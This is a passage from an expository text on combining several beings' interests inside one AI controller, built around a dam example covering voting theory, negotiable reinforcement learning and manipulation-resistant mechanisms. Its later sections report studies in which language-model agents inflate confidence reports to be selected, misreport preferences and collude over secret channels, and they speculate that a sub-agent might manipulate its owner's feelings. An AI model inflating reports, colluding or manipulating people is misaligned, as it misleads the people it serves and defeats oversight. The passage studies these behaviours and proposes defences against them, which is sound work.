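Kenneth Arrow proved that this problem extends beyond majority voting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), when there are three or more options, no procedure can turn every possible combination of individual rankings into a collective ranking without cycles while also respecting unanimous preferences, judging each pair of options separately and having no dictator. Simpkins and Isbell adapted this result for arbiters.

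There are several ways to avoid the theorem's result. One is available if some combinations of rankings never occur, which may be the case here. The three plans can be placed on a line by how much water they leave in the river. In 1948 Duncan Black showed that majority voting among an odd number of voters gives a consistent ranking if each voter has a favourite point on such a line and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. The cycle above required the salmon to prefer a nearly dry river to a moderately full one. Cycles are more plausible when plans also differ in timing and temperature, and so no longer fit on one line.

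Voters can also grade the options instead of ranking them. With an odd number of voters, ordering the options by their median grade satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. But the voters must mean roughly the same thing by "good" and "terrible". If their standards can differ widely, an impossibility result similar to Arrow's applies.

Sen found that giving the procedure each individual's utilities, and not just a ranking, escapes the theorem only if the utilities are comparable between individuals. Blackorby and Bossert (2004) argue in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that richer and comparable information about well-being is the most promising escape. So designers who choose voting to avoid comparing the farmer's well-being with the salmon's may still need to compare them.

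### Ethical theories in control of a trolley

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) tests arbiters for sub-agents that have no common scale. Its sub-agents represent ethical theories rather than beings. One theory is utilitarianism, which counts all harms, and another is a form of deontology that counts only harms the agent causes. Each theory has a credence, the designer's probability that it is correct, which works like a being's weight.

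A credence-weighted sum is sensitive to the scale of each theory's scores. Multiplying deontology's scores by ten changed what the agent did, even though the new scores represent the same preferences. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore wanted each theory's influence to depend on its credence and not on the size of its scores. They call this principle proportional say and built two arbiters based on it.

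Nash voting takes its name from the Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no participant can do better by changing only its own strategy. It is unrelated to the Nash product. Every sub-agent gets the same voting budget for an episode. At each step it casts a vote of any size for or against every action, and these votes use up its budget. The arbiter multiplies each sub-agent's votes by the credence in its theory, adds them up and takes the action with the highest total. The sub-agents learn to vote by competing with one another.

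Variance voting removes the tactics. The arbiter calculates each theory's votes from its Q-values, which it puts on a common scale:

V(s, a) = Σᵢ Cᵢ (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / σᵢ

Cᵢ is the theory's credence, and μᵢ(s) is the average of its Q-values over the actions available in state s. The variance σᵢ² measures how widely its Q-values differ between actions, averaged over the states that the agent visits. If we treat the dam as a single decision and use equal weights, the formula gives Irrigate 1.21, Share 0.07 and Even −1.28. Doubling the salmon's scores or adding 10 to them does not change these results.

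The test environments were small grids based on the trolley problem. In the simplest, a runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent reaches a switch that diverts it towards one bystander. Utilitarianism's case for switching gets stronger as X grows, but under Nash voting the theory with the higher credence always won, whatever X was. Each sub-agent had only one decision to vote on, so it had no reason to save any of its voting budget. When an episode contained two trolleys and the sub-agents didn't know how many people the second would threaten, they sometimes saved their votes if the first threatened only a few. Under variance voting, the outcome depended on X in both versions.

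Another grid offered a compromise:

| Theory | Push a man in front of the trolley | Divert it towards 2 people | Let it hit X people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Diverting the trolley is a compromise that neither theory ranks first. Nash voting never chose it, apart from minor artifacts, while variance voting chose it when the credences were fairly close. If we treat this as a single decision with X = 5 and equal credences, diverting gets a total of about 0.4 under variance voting, and each of the other actions gets about −0.2. Nash voting occasionally compromised when the researchers trained its sub-agents without a fixed opponent, so it failed to compromise partly because the sub-agents had learned too well how to defeat each other.

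Variance voting failed in a third grid, where the agent could also trigger a "doomsday" that both theories rated as the worst option. The agent never triggered it, but in many situations having the option changed the agent's decision from switching to doing nothing. Doomsday was worth −300 to utilitarianism and −10 to deontology, so it increased the spread of utilitarianism's values much more, and dividing by that spread weakened utilitarianism's votes on everything else. This violates Arrow's condition that the choice between two options should not depend on a third. Adding doomsday did not affect Nash voting. Variance voting has the same problem in the dam example, where it switches from Irrigate to Share if the designers add a plan to drain the reservoir that is worth 0 to all three parties. The designers could prevent this by deleting a plan that everyone ranks last, but not if a sub-agent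 with even a tiny weight favoured it.

A fourth grid, in which the agent had to lie to a guard before it could push the man, confirmed the danger of the illusion of control. When the sub-agents used ordinary Q-learning, the agent often told the lie and then didn't push, a poor result under both theories. With Sarsa it did this only rarely, and small instabilities in training caused those cases.

These results are better evidence of how the methods fail than of how often they would fail elsewhere. The researchers ran each variant once. Nash voting was often unstable, and for unstable runs they showed the stage of training they judged closest to equilibrium. They also constructed a case in which variance voting can never settle, because adopting either action changes the variances in favour of the other.

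A small change in the definition of proportional say can also reverse a decision. Suppose each theory's voting budget, rather than its number of votes, is proportional to its credence, and n votes use n² of the budget. Deontology with a credence of 0.4 then gets √0.4 ≈ 0.63 votes, and utilitarianism with 0.6 gets 0.77. If the designer splits deontology into two variants that agree about the case, with a credence of 0.2 each, they get 0.89 votes together and win. Anyone who could split the salmon into a spring run and an autumn run could gain votes the same way, so Ecoffet and Lehman make the votes proportional to credence instead.

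Both methods have a more basic problem when sub-agents represent beings rather than theories. Ecoffet and Lehman assume that the theories' scores may be fundamentally incomparable, in which case a difference in the size of the numbers means nothing. But a difference between a farmer's scores and a fish's might show that one has far more at stake than the other. If the three plans were worth 6.2, 6.1 and 6.0 to the farmer, variance voting would give the farmer the same influence as if they were worth 10, 8 and 6. Equalising the scales prevents a sub-agent from gaining influence through inflated units, but it also hides real differences in what is at stake. Ecoffet and Lehman also mention asking human experts to supply a common scale, which would leave those differences visible.

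### Voting rules inside trained models

Research since 2025 has applied the same theory to language models, where the aggregation rule is usually implicit. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls the loss function, the formula that training minimises, a "hidden ballot box". *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) explains that, under the standard loss used in RLHF, the reward model that best fits the comparisons ranks the outputs in the same order as a Borda count. A monolithic agent trained this way therefore has the Borda count's faults, including its sensitivity to irrelevant options. Halpern (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, surveys work on when an alignment method is certain to violate conditions like Arrow's.

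Some of this work tries to repair the rule. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm for reward models that are weighted sums of features. On synthetic and real preference data, the algorithm's rankings contradicted unanimous or majority preferences less often than those of the usual model. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* also assumes that preferences depend linearly on features. It proves that maximising total welfare is then a linear optimisation problem, and that designers can build in objectives other than the utilitarian sum. Its examples use real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems.

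In one simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), people's preferences among colours formed a cycle, and a model trained with RLHF always gave the same arbitrary colour. The paper argues for a maximal lottery, which picks options at random with probabilities chosen so that no alternative would beat the lottery by a majority. Given the cyclic rankings of the dam plans, each plan would have a probability of one third.

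Ecoffet and Lehman warn against lotteries that give every theory a chance in proportion to its credence, because an agent that draws at every step will sooner or later press a button that is wrong according to theories holding 99.9% of the credence. A maximal lottery avoids this because an option that beats every other by a majority is certain to win. With the original scores, that option is Irrigate, so the salmon would do no better than under majority voting.

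*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists maximal lotteries and a maximin version of RLHF among the methods that make the rule more explicit, but cautions that some of these connections are not yet settled practice. These methods don't determine which rule a developer should adopt. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, argue that affected groups should have a say at every stage of development, from whether to build a system at all to what its training should reward. They would also have a democratic process, such as a deliberative council with expert advisers, set each group's weight. For the dam, such a council could set the salmon's weight, the disagreement point or the floor, and the salmon's guardians would need a seat on it.

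## What if the represented beings hold different beliefs about the world?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that technical arguments for aggregating preferences in AI usually appeal to Harsanyi's theorem. The theorem requires shared beliefs, but the farmer may expect a wet autumn while the biologists who speak for the salmon expect a dry one.

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) worked out how a single agent should act on behalf of parties with different beliefs. Critch and Russell presented the result again the same year. Critch hoped that rival countries would rather share a powerful AI system than race to build separate ones.

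### Betting with a cake

In the example both papers use, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each of them gets 30 points from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none, and neither cares what colour it is. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. They have to agree on the robot's policy before anyone sees the cake.

If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20 points. Suppose the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice if the cake is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice then expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27 points, and so does Bob. Both prefer this policy, which amounts to a bet on the cake's colour.

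A robot that sees the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum of utilities can't carry out this policy. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, giving Alice the whole cake is worth 30r, splitting it is worth 20, and giving it all to Bob is worth 30(1 − r), regardless of the cake's colour. The robot therefore gives Alice the cake if r is above 2/3, gives it to Bob if r is below 1/3, and splits it in between. At exactly 2/3, giving Alice the cake ties with splitting it, so the robot could choose between them by colour, but Bob would never get more than half a cake. At 1/3, the same is true of Alice. Whatever r is, at least one of them expects 20 points or less.

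### How the weights change

The solution is to apply the weights before the robot sees the cake, to what each party expects by its own beliefs. Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal, as the parties themselves judge it in advance, only if it maximises such a sum for some choice of starting weights. After a series of observations o₁, …, oₜ, the agent must then choose the action that maximises

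Σᵢ wᵢ · Pᵢ(o₁, …, oₜ) · Eᵢ[Uᵢ]

Here wᵢ is party i's starting weight, and Pᵢ(o₁, …, oₜ) is the probability party i assigned in advance to the agent's observations, given the agent's actions. Eᵢ[Uᵢ] is the utility party i now expects from the action. The agent uses each party's own beliefs to judge what is good for that party, and multiplies the party's starting weight by how well those beliefs predicted the observations.

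If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's share of the total weight becomes

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

and Bob's becomes 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake is now worth 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it is worth 20, and giving it to Bob is worth 3. If a second cake arrives, about which they hold the same beliefs, and it is also red, Alice's weight rises to 0.81/0.82, or 98.8%. A green one would return them to equal weights. When everyone has the same beliefs, every weight is multiplied by the same number, so their ratios stay constant and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's fixed sum.

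The proof uses an imaginary hidden coin, tossed at the start with the parties' weights as its odds. If it lands on Alice's side, the world works as Alice believes and the agent should maximise her utility, and likewise for Bob. The agent doesn't know how the coin landed, so it updates its belief about the coin from its observations using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities. The probabilities it gives the two sides then serve as the parties' weights. Critch calls the coin a fiction because it ties what is true to what is worth wanting. He suggests that a person whose mind worked this way might feel that observing the world had answered a moral question.

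*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012) studies gamblers who stake a fraction of their wealth that depends on how far their beliefs differ from the market's odds. After each result, their shares of the total wealth also change by Bayes' rule. If Alice and Bob started with equal savings and bet this way, Alice would have 90% of the money after the cake turned out to be red.

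The theorem doesn't determine the starting weights. The bet on the cake is optimal whenever Alice's starting weight is between 2/11 and 9/11, and a policy that ignores Bob completely is also Pareto-optimal. Critch therefore requires a deal not only to be Pareto-optimal but also to give each party more than it could get without the others.

### A robot on a frozen lake

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a small agent of this kind. Their program combines the parties' models into one planning problem that includes the hidden coin. It then computes a policy by point-based value iteration, a method that plans for a sample of possible beliefs (here 331) instead of all of them.

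They tested it on a simulated frozen lake, a grid with two goals. Principal 1 wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and was certain every move would work. Principal 2 wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed the ice was slippery and one move in five would take the agent to the wrong square. In the first test, the ice was not slippery. The agent set off towards goal 2, but principal 1 had given each successful move a probability of 1, and principal 2 had given it only 0.8. After eight successful moves, principal 2's weight relative to principal 1's had fallen to 0.8⁸, or about 17%, of its starting value. The agent then turned towards goal 1.

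In the second test, the ice was slippery and the first move failed. Principal 1 had given a failed move a probability of zero, so its weight dropped to zero, and no later observation could have raised it. A designer could avoid this by not letting any sub-agent treat an outcome as impossible.

Desai and colleagues also estimated how the losing party would rate its prospects at each point of the journey, by running 100 simulations from that point under the party's own beliefs. Principal 2 expected to do well until the agent turned, and then its estimate fell sharply. Principal 1 knew after one move that it would get nothing.

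The experiment shows that the mechanism does what the theorem requires, but it tests a very easy case. The NeurIPS reviews of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2018) point out that the agent could always see where it was, although the theory also covers agents that can't. One reviewer objected to the word "learning" because the program plans from models it receives in advance. Another doubted that people could state their beliefs precisely enough, and thought people often prefer a fair deal to a Pareto-optimal one that favours somebody else.

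### What the losing side has to accept

After a red cake, Bob gets nothing and has a strong reason to demand half. Critch and Russell acknowledge that such a contract works only if the parties still uphold it after its bets are settled. Bob may not think he was wrong, because he gave red a 10% chance and can blame bad luck. If the salmon lost their water this way, they would have no means of getting it back, whereas a town could elect a new council and retake control of the gates.

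The theorem also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Alice knows that Bob is 90% sure of green, yet she remains 90% sure of red. This is odd if Bob might have visited the bakery, since his confidence would be evidence for green. Critch suggests that Alice could offer Bob some of her weight in return for what he knows. For the dam, giving every sub-agent the same rainfall records before asking for a forecast would be simpler and might remove much of the disagreement.

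Small differences in accuracy can have large effects if they persist. Suppose the controller serves only the farmer and the salmon, starts with equal weights and chooses among Irrigate, Share and Even every month. Share scores highest at first, with 6.5 points against 6 for Even and 5.5 for Irrigate. If the farmer's sub-agent gave each month's actual rainfall a probability of 60% and the salmon's gave it 50%, the farmer's weight relative to the salmon's would grow by a factor of 1.2 a month. After four months it would be more than twice the salmon's, and the controller would switch to Irrigate. After a year it would be almost nine times the salmon's, although the salmon would need as much water as before.

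Economists know this effect from markets. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that in its model economy, discount factors and beliefs entirely determine which consumers survive in a Pareto-optimal allocation and which end up with nothing. How much someone needs the goods makes no difference. One defence of the rule is that each party accepted the bet because it expected to win. This is reasonable for Alice and Bob, who are risking their own cake, but less so for the biologists, who would be betting with the salmon's water.

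Salmon can't agree to a bet or state probabilities for next month's rainfall. A fish may behave as if it expected cool water upstream, but the formula requires a probability for everything the controller might observe, including gauge readings that mean nothing to a fish. A human guardian or a statistical model would have to supply these probabilities, and the salmon would then gain or lose influence depending on how accurate they were. One remedy is to give the salmon's sub-agent the same forecast as the farmer's, which keeps the ratio between their weights constant.

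### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Alice and Bob both prefer the bet, but they can't both be right about the cake. If p is the true probability of red, the bet gives Alice an expected 30p points and Bob 30(1 − p). These add up to 30, so at least one of them can expect no more than 15, while a split would have given each of them 20. Mongin (2016, written in 1997) called this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity".

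*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who agree to a duel. Each values winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0 and dying at −5. Both prefer to fight because each thinks he has at least an 85% chance of winning. The paper argues that their agreement gives society no reason to approve of the duel, since they agree only because their beliefs contradict each other.

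*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a test for such cases. A change that everyone prefers counts as an improvement only if there is a single belief that would also lead them all to prefer it if they shared it. The cake bet fails because Alice would take it only if she thought the probability of red was above 2/3, and Bob only if he thought it was below 1/3. But a deal can pass the test even if the people making it disagree. In one of the paper's examples, an inventor is 90% sure that her company will succeed, and an investor who thinks the chance is only 30% puts up the money for half the profit. Both would want the deal at either probability, because the investor is willing to take a risk that the inventor wants to avoid.

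Forbidding bets can also do harm. If the cake really has a 90% chance of being red, Alice is right to want the bet, and a compulsory split gives her 7 fewer points in expectation. The split is better for both of them only if the true probability lies between 1/3 and 2/3. Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015), in *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, face the same problem with financial markets. They prove that when traders' beliefs differ, an allocation that leaves each trader something and is Pareto-optimal by those beliefs can't be Pareto-optimal by the true probabilities, whatever these are. Because a regulator doesn't know the true probabilities either, Blume and colleagues use simulations to look for limits on trade that would help under a wide range of possible truths.

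### One forecast for everyone

The main alternative is for all the sub-agents to share one world model. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler give an argument for this that requires society to respect unanimous indifference between options only when everyone agrees on their probabilities. They prove that society meets this requirement exactly when its belief is a weighted combination of individual beliefs and its utility a weighted combination of individual utilities. With equal weights, the shared probability that the cake is red is 50%, and the robot splits the cake.

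The shared forecast can still give more weight to the party whose model predicts better. After the first red cake, Bayes' rule gives Alice's model 90% of the weight in the forecast, and the predicted chance that a second cake will be red rises from 50% to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Alice's interests still count for half. The separate-beliefs agent can't adjust these weights separately, because it uses the same number to weight a party's forecasts and its interests.

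Alice and Bob each give up 7 points that they expected to win. More generally, an agent with one belief and one utility function can't respect everything that people with conflicting beliefs agree on. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) recounts earlier proofs that requiring society to respect all such agreements leads to dictatorship. It then gives each person a range of priors instead of one, some more plausible than others, and finds that the impossibility can return. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) also lets people hold several priors, and adds a requirement that society never prefer an option that nobody prefers. Society can meet both requirements only if everyone shares a single prior. The earlier proofs don't apply to Critch and Russell's agent because its hidden coin ties each belief to a utility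 function, so the agent has no single belief about the world separate from its values.

Averaging forecasts can also discard information. Suppose a campsite floods whenever two tributaries are both high, and only then. The farmer has seen that the first is high, the townsperson has seen that the second is high, and each thinks there is a 50% chance that the other tributary is high. Each therefore puts the risk of a flood at 50%, and the average is also 50%, although together they have seen enough to be certain of a flood. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) calls this problem "complementary ignorance" and uses it to criticise the rule that society should follow people whenever their probabilities agree. A shared world model should therefore combine people's observations where it can, and average their opinions only where they still disagree.

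The farmer loses the right to have the controller judge his interests by his own forecast. If he correctly expects the drought to last and the shared model does not, he may run out of water he would have asked the controller to save. But if he wrongly expects rain within a week, an agent that used his beliefs might empty the reservoir on his behalf, and his weight would fall only after the rain failed to come. The salmon lose less because they had no forecast of their own, and they no longer lose influence when a guardian predicts badly.

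A shared model still allows some arrangements that depend on the weather. Suppose the farmer gets priority in dry months and the salmon get it in wet ones, and each time the favoured party gains 6 points and the other loses 1. The farmer benefits on average if more than one month in seven is dry, and the salmon benefit if fewer than six in seven are. The arrangement would therefore pass the no-betting test even if the farmer expected 80% of months to be dry and the biologists expected 30%. A controller with a shared forecast and equal weights would also adopt it, because it adds 5 points to the total in either kind of month.

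The greater risk is an error in the model itself. If the dam's operator builds the model and it underestimates how warm the river gets at low flow, every sub-agent will underestimate the harm to the fish, and comparing their scores won't reveal the mistake. A second forecast from the salmon's guardians would help expose it. The controller could trust each forecast according to its past accuracy, without letting that accuracy affect how much water the salmon are due.

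## Can a sub-agent gain by misreporting its being's interests?

The arbiter relies only on the sub-agents' reports. In the dam example, honest scores add up to 21 for Irrigate, 20 for Share and 18 for Even, so the controller irrigates and the salmon get 1 point. Suppose the salmon's sub-agent exaggerates, reporting scores of 0, 5 and 10 for the three plans instead of 1, 5 and 6. The totals become 20, 20 and 22, and the controller chooses Even. The salmon gain 5 points, while the farmer and the townsperson lose 4 each.

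The farmer's sub-agent can exaggerate too. If it reports 10 for Irrigate and 0 for the other plans, the totals become 20, 12 and 16, and the controller irrigates again. Nothing the salmon's sub-agent could report on a scale from 0 to 10 would change that. Honest reports would have led to the same plan, but the scores no longer show how much any being has at stake.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

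Replacing the sum with another rule doesn't solve the problem. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about voting rules that always pick a single winner without using chance. As Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, state it, if there are at least three options and voters may rank them in any order, at least one of the following is true:

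- One particular voter always gets their first choice.
- Some option can never win.
- A voter can sometimes get a better result by misreporting.

An election with three voters illustrates the third case. Each voter names one option, and ties go to the option earliest in the alphabet. The first voter names a and the second names b. The third prefers c, then b, then a. If the third voter honestly names c, all three options tie and a wins. If the third voter names b instead, b wins, which that voter prefers to a. Gibbard also proved a more general version that covers reports other than rankings, such as scores.

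The theorem's conditions suggest some ways to avoid this problem. If the plans can be ordered on a line so that each sub-agent likes a plan less the further it lies from its favourite in either direction, as in Duncan Black's result, the arbiter can choose the median favourite, and nobody gains by lying. For the dam, the median is Irrigate. But this works partly because the arbiter never asks how much anyone would lose. The arbiter could also pick a sub-agent at random and follow its first choice. That also removes the motive to lie, but it gives the salmon their worst plan two times in three and never chooses the compromise.

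Some voting rules make a successful lie hard to compute, at least in the worst case. Conitzer and Walsh describe a fast method for finding one under many other rules, including the Borda count. This difficulty is also weak protection when the voters are computers. It could even make the vote less fair, since a well-funded irrigation company could pay for a longer search than the salmon's guardians could.

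### Sub-agents that predict and sub-agents that compete

The theorem shows that a sub-agent can gain by lying, but some sub-agents have no motive to lie. In Q-decomposition, a sub-agent is not rewarded for getting the farmer his favourite plan, and if it overstates the value of irrigation to him, training corrects the error. But the farmer does have a motive to lie, and so does anyone else who supplies the rewards or answers the questions that the sub-agent learns from.

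Ecoffet and Lehman's Nash voting is different because its sub-agents learned by competing for outcomes. Training a capable sub-agent to win for its being may reinforce exaggeration as a tactic.

Language models can fall somewhere in between, because a prompt can give them an incentive that they weren't trained to pursue. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked six agents to state how confident they were that their search results were relevant. A coordinator would use only the two most confident agents. Telling the agents that they would be rewarded for being selected raised their stated confidence by about 22 percentage points. Adding a reward for accuracy cut the increase to 7 points. A small exaggeration could still win the whole reward for selection while reducing accuracy only slightly, and about half of the agents that could gain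 a place by inflating their reports did so.

A sub-agent could also misreport its being's interests without anyone benefiting. Two studies tested language models on matching, where a program assigns participants to places according to their stated preferences. In *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), all four model families misreported under a rule that makes honesty the best strategy. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), agents that lied under an easily manipulated rule got better matches at others' expense, but those that lied under a more complicated rule often hurt themselves.

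### Teaching a shared robot

In an assistance game, a robot helps a person without knowing at first what the person wants. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends this model to several people. Each person demonstrates the task, and the robot infers what they value and acts for the group. People who know the robot will use their demonstrations this way have a reason to distort them.

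One family of learning methods makes the robot match the average of what it sees. Suppose the farmer wants the irrigation gate open for 8 hours a day and the townsperson wants 4. Honest demonstrations lead the robot to open it for 6. If the farmer opens it for 12 instead, the average is 8, which is exactly what he wants. With N people, someone who wants an average of t should demonstrate

N·t − (the sum of everyone else's demonstrations)

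or come as close to that as possible. In a small simulated grid, a program that searched for one person's best demonstration found that honesty was best when the other person had similar tastes. Distortion was better when the other person cared only about something the first person didn't value at all.

Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in a second paper called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, propose a remedy based on demonstrations that have real consequences. If the farmer floods his own field for 12 hours to mislead the robot, he may lose part of his crop. His total payoff is

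β × (reward from his own demonstration) + (reward from what the robot does later)

where β measures how much the demonstration matters to him. The paper calls an arrangement "collegial" when people earn enough of their reward through their own work. If rewards are whole numbers no larger than M, and β is greater than M, honesty is always best. For a single choice, this is because a lie costs at least β points, and the robot can't give back more than M.

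A smaller β also reduces the opportunities to gain by lying. In a vote with three people and three options, lying can be beneficial for a third of all possible preferences when demonstrations have no consequences. The share falls to a ninth when the demonstration matters as much as the robot's choice.

But β will often be small in practice. If a controller learns for one summer and then runs the dam for twenty, the farmer's β is about 0.05. In the paper's grid simulation, the strategic person became honest only when β was above 100. The method suits cases where lying continues to do the liar substantial harm. The paper suggests, for example, that Microsoft's chatbot Tay would have avoided its trouble if it had learned from people's work accounts. Salmon behavior is also reliable evidence of the salmon's interests, because a fish that avoids warm water doesn't know that a controller is watching.

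### Limits, budgets and payments

The simplest remedy is to limit the stakes a sub-agent can claim. In the model of shared control in their first paper, Fickinger and colleagues assume that everyone's utilities add up to the same total. If each party in the dam example divides 100 points in proportion to its honest scores, Irrigate gets 93, Share 105 and Even 101. But the salmon's sub-agent can still make Even win by putting all 100 of its points there. Like variance voting, a fixed total also hides real differences in how much each party has at stake.

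If each sub-agent has a fixed number of votes for the year, one that exaggerates its being's needs in March has fewer votes left for August. But giving every sub-agent the same number favours beings whose needs come at particular times. A farmer's sub-agent can save votes all winter for the growing season, while the salmon's sub-agent has to vote for water every month and may run out of votes in a drought.

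Another option is to limit the effect of extreme reports. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single strategic rater can make an existing RLHF method's result almost arbitrarily bad. The paper's alternative learns how much weight each rater puts on each feature and takes the median. If the farmer, the townsperson and the salmon's guardian give river water weights of 0, 1 and 6, raising the 6 to 60 would increase the average from about 2 to 20 but leave the median at 1. However, the median also disregards how far the guardian's honest 6 exceeds the other weights.

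The method is only approximately immune to lying, and its guarantee assumes that the features can vary independently. That assumption fails for a dam, because water sent to the fields can't stay in the river. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without such assumptions, any fully immune method for k raters can achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible total welfare in the worst case.

Payments make exaggeration expensive without limiting what anyone can report. Under the pivot rule, each party pays for the loss that its report imposes on the others:

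payment = (the best total the others could get without it) − (the total they get under the chosen plan)

Without the salmon, the farmer and the townsperson would get 20 points from Irrigate. If the salmon's sub-agent exaggerates enough to make Even win, the other two get 12, so the salmon gain 5 points but are charged 8. With honest scores, they would have been charged nothing. The rule works in general because a party's payoff after the charge equals the true total for everyone, apart from an amount its own report can't change, so it does best by helping the arbiter maximise that total.

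But salmon have no money, and willingness to pay measures need poorly when some people are richer than others. The operator also can't return each payment to whoever made it, because that would remove the incentive to report honestly. Zhou and colleagues tested payments among language models, using a tool that told each agent what every possible report would earn. When agents were rewarded only for accuracy, 75% of those that could cross the selection cutoff by inflating their reports did so. Cancelling the benefit of being selected cut this to 2%, and adding a pivot charge cut it to 1%. Their scheme requires someone to check some reports against the truth, which is possible for a salmon sub-agent's forecasts but not for its points.

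### Changing what the being wants

A party could also gain influence by changing its real interests, which even a perfect lie detector wouldn't prevent. Suppose the salmon have two sub-agents, so that honest totals are 22 for Irrigate, 25 for Share and 24 for Even. The farmer then replaces his wheat with an orchard, which will die if it misses a summer's water. His honest scores change from 10, 8 and 6 to 10, 2 and 0. Irrigate now wins with 22 points, against 19 for Share and 18 for Even, and he gets 10 points instead of 8.

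People can do the same with their feelings. If Alice becomes furious whenever she gets less than a whole cake, a robot that maximises total utility has a reason to give her all of it. She might begin by pretending, then find it useful to become someone who really feels that way. A sub-agent that talks to its owner every day could cause this change in him without being asked, by dwelling on each hour of water he loses. If training rewards it for winning decisions, it may learn to do this, and its reports of his feelings would still be accurate.

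One response is to rely on what each party wanted before the bargaining began. For an AI, the evidence might include its training records. But it is hard to tell whether a party later changed its preferences sincerely or as a tactic, and a controller that ignored every change would fail a farmer who switched crops for good reasons.

Pivot payments would discourage the orchard trick. With wheat, the farmer would pay 1 point and keep 7 of his 8. With the orchard, he would pay 6 and keep 4 of his 10. In general, if no misreport benefits a being, then changing its interests to produce the same report doesn't benefit it either, as judged by its original interests. The practical problems with payments would remain.

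### Incompatible demands

Sub-agents that can refuse a deal may also gain by committing in advance to what they will reject. If the farmer's sub-agent commits to rejecting anything below 9 points, the others may have to accept Irrigate. But if the salmon's sub-agent has already committed to rejecting anything below 5, no plan satisfies both. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, describes two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can verify what the other has done.

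The group is studying ways to reduce the damage without agreeing on a fair division. In one, the parties bargain as usual but agree that, if talks fail, they will accept the outcome of a simulated conflict instead of having a real one. This could backfire if the parties demand more because failed talks would do less harm. A simpler option for a composite agent is to give no sub-agent a veto. An arbiter that adds up scores can always choose a plan, although the sub-agents can still exaggerate.

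### Sub-agents built on one model

Sub-agents built from the same language model would tend to share its mistakes, and sub-agents built from different models would still tend to share many. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had chosen among the wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 33% of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

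*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If n forecasts have equally large errors with correlation ρ, the variance of their average, as a fraction of one forecast's variance, is

ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

With ρ = 0.77, averaging even a million forecasts would leave 77% of a single forecast's variance. Voting has the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84% of the time, compared with 91% for the best single model.

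Collusion requires coordination as well as similarity. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave a secret channel to some of the language-model agents in a cooperative team. Most of the models tested showed some tendency to collude without being told to, although agents often planned to collude and then didn't act on the plan. A secret channel can therefore be enough to start collusion, but the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen in a deployed system.

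Collusion can also defeat the pivot rule. With two salmon sub-agents, honest reports lead to Share. If both report 10 for Even and 0 for everything else, Even wins with 32 points. Even would still win by 22 to 20 if either one were removed, so neither changes the result alone and neither is charged. If only one had exaggerated, it would have been charged 3 points and ended up worse off than if it had been honest.

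An operator can make this harder by giving the sub-agents no private channel and recording everything they send to one another. Nakamura and colleagues recommend examining actions as well as messages, since either can look harmless on its own. Copies of one model might also settle on the same exaggeration without communicating, because each can expect the others to reason as it does. The messages would then contain no evidence of this, and the operator would have to compare the scores with evidence from outside the system, such as the guardians' own forecasts.

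## When do many sub-agents amount to one stable agent?

Two salmon sub-agents that collude have in effect formed a smaller agent inside the larger one. Whether the whole controller behaves like one agent, and whether its members would keep it as it is, depends on how the members make decisions together. The simplest arrangement to analyse gives every member a veto.

### A committee of vetoes

Suppose the controller serves only the farmer and the salmon, and changes its current plan only if neither sub-agent objects. It can follow Even, Share, or Delay, which is Share carried out two weeks late.

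| Plan | Farmer | Salmon |
|---|---|---|
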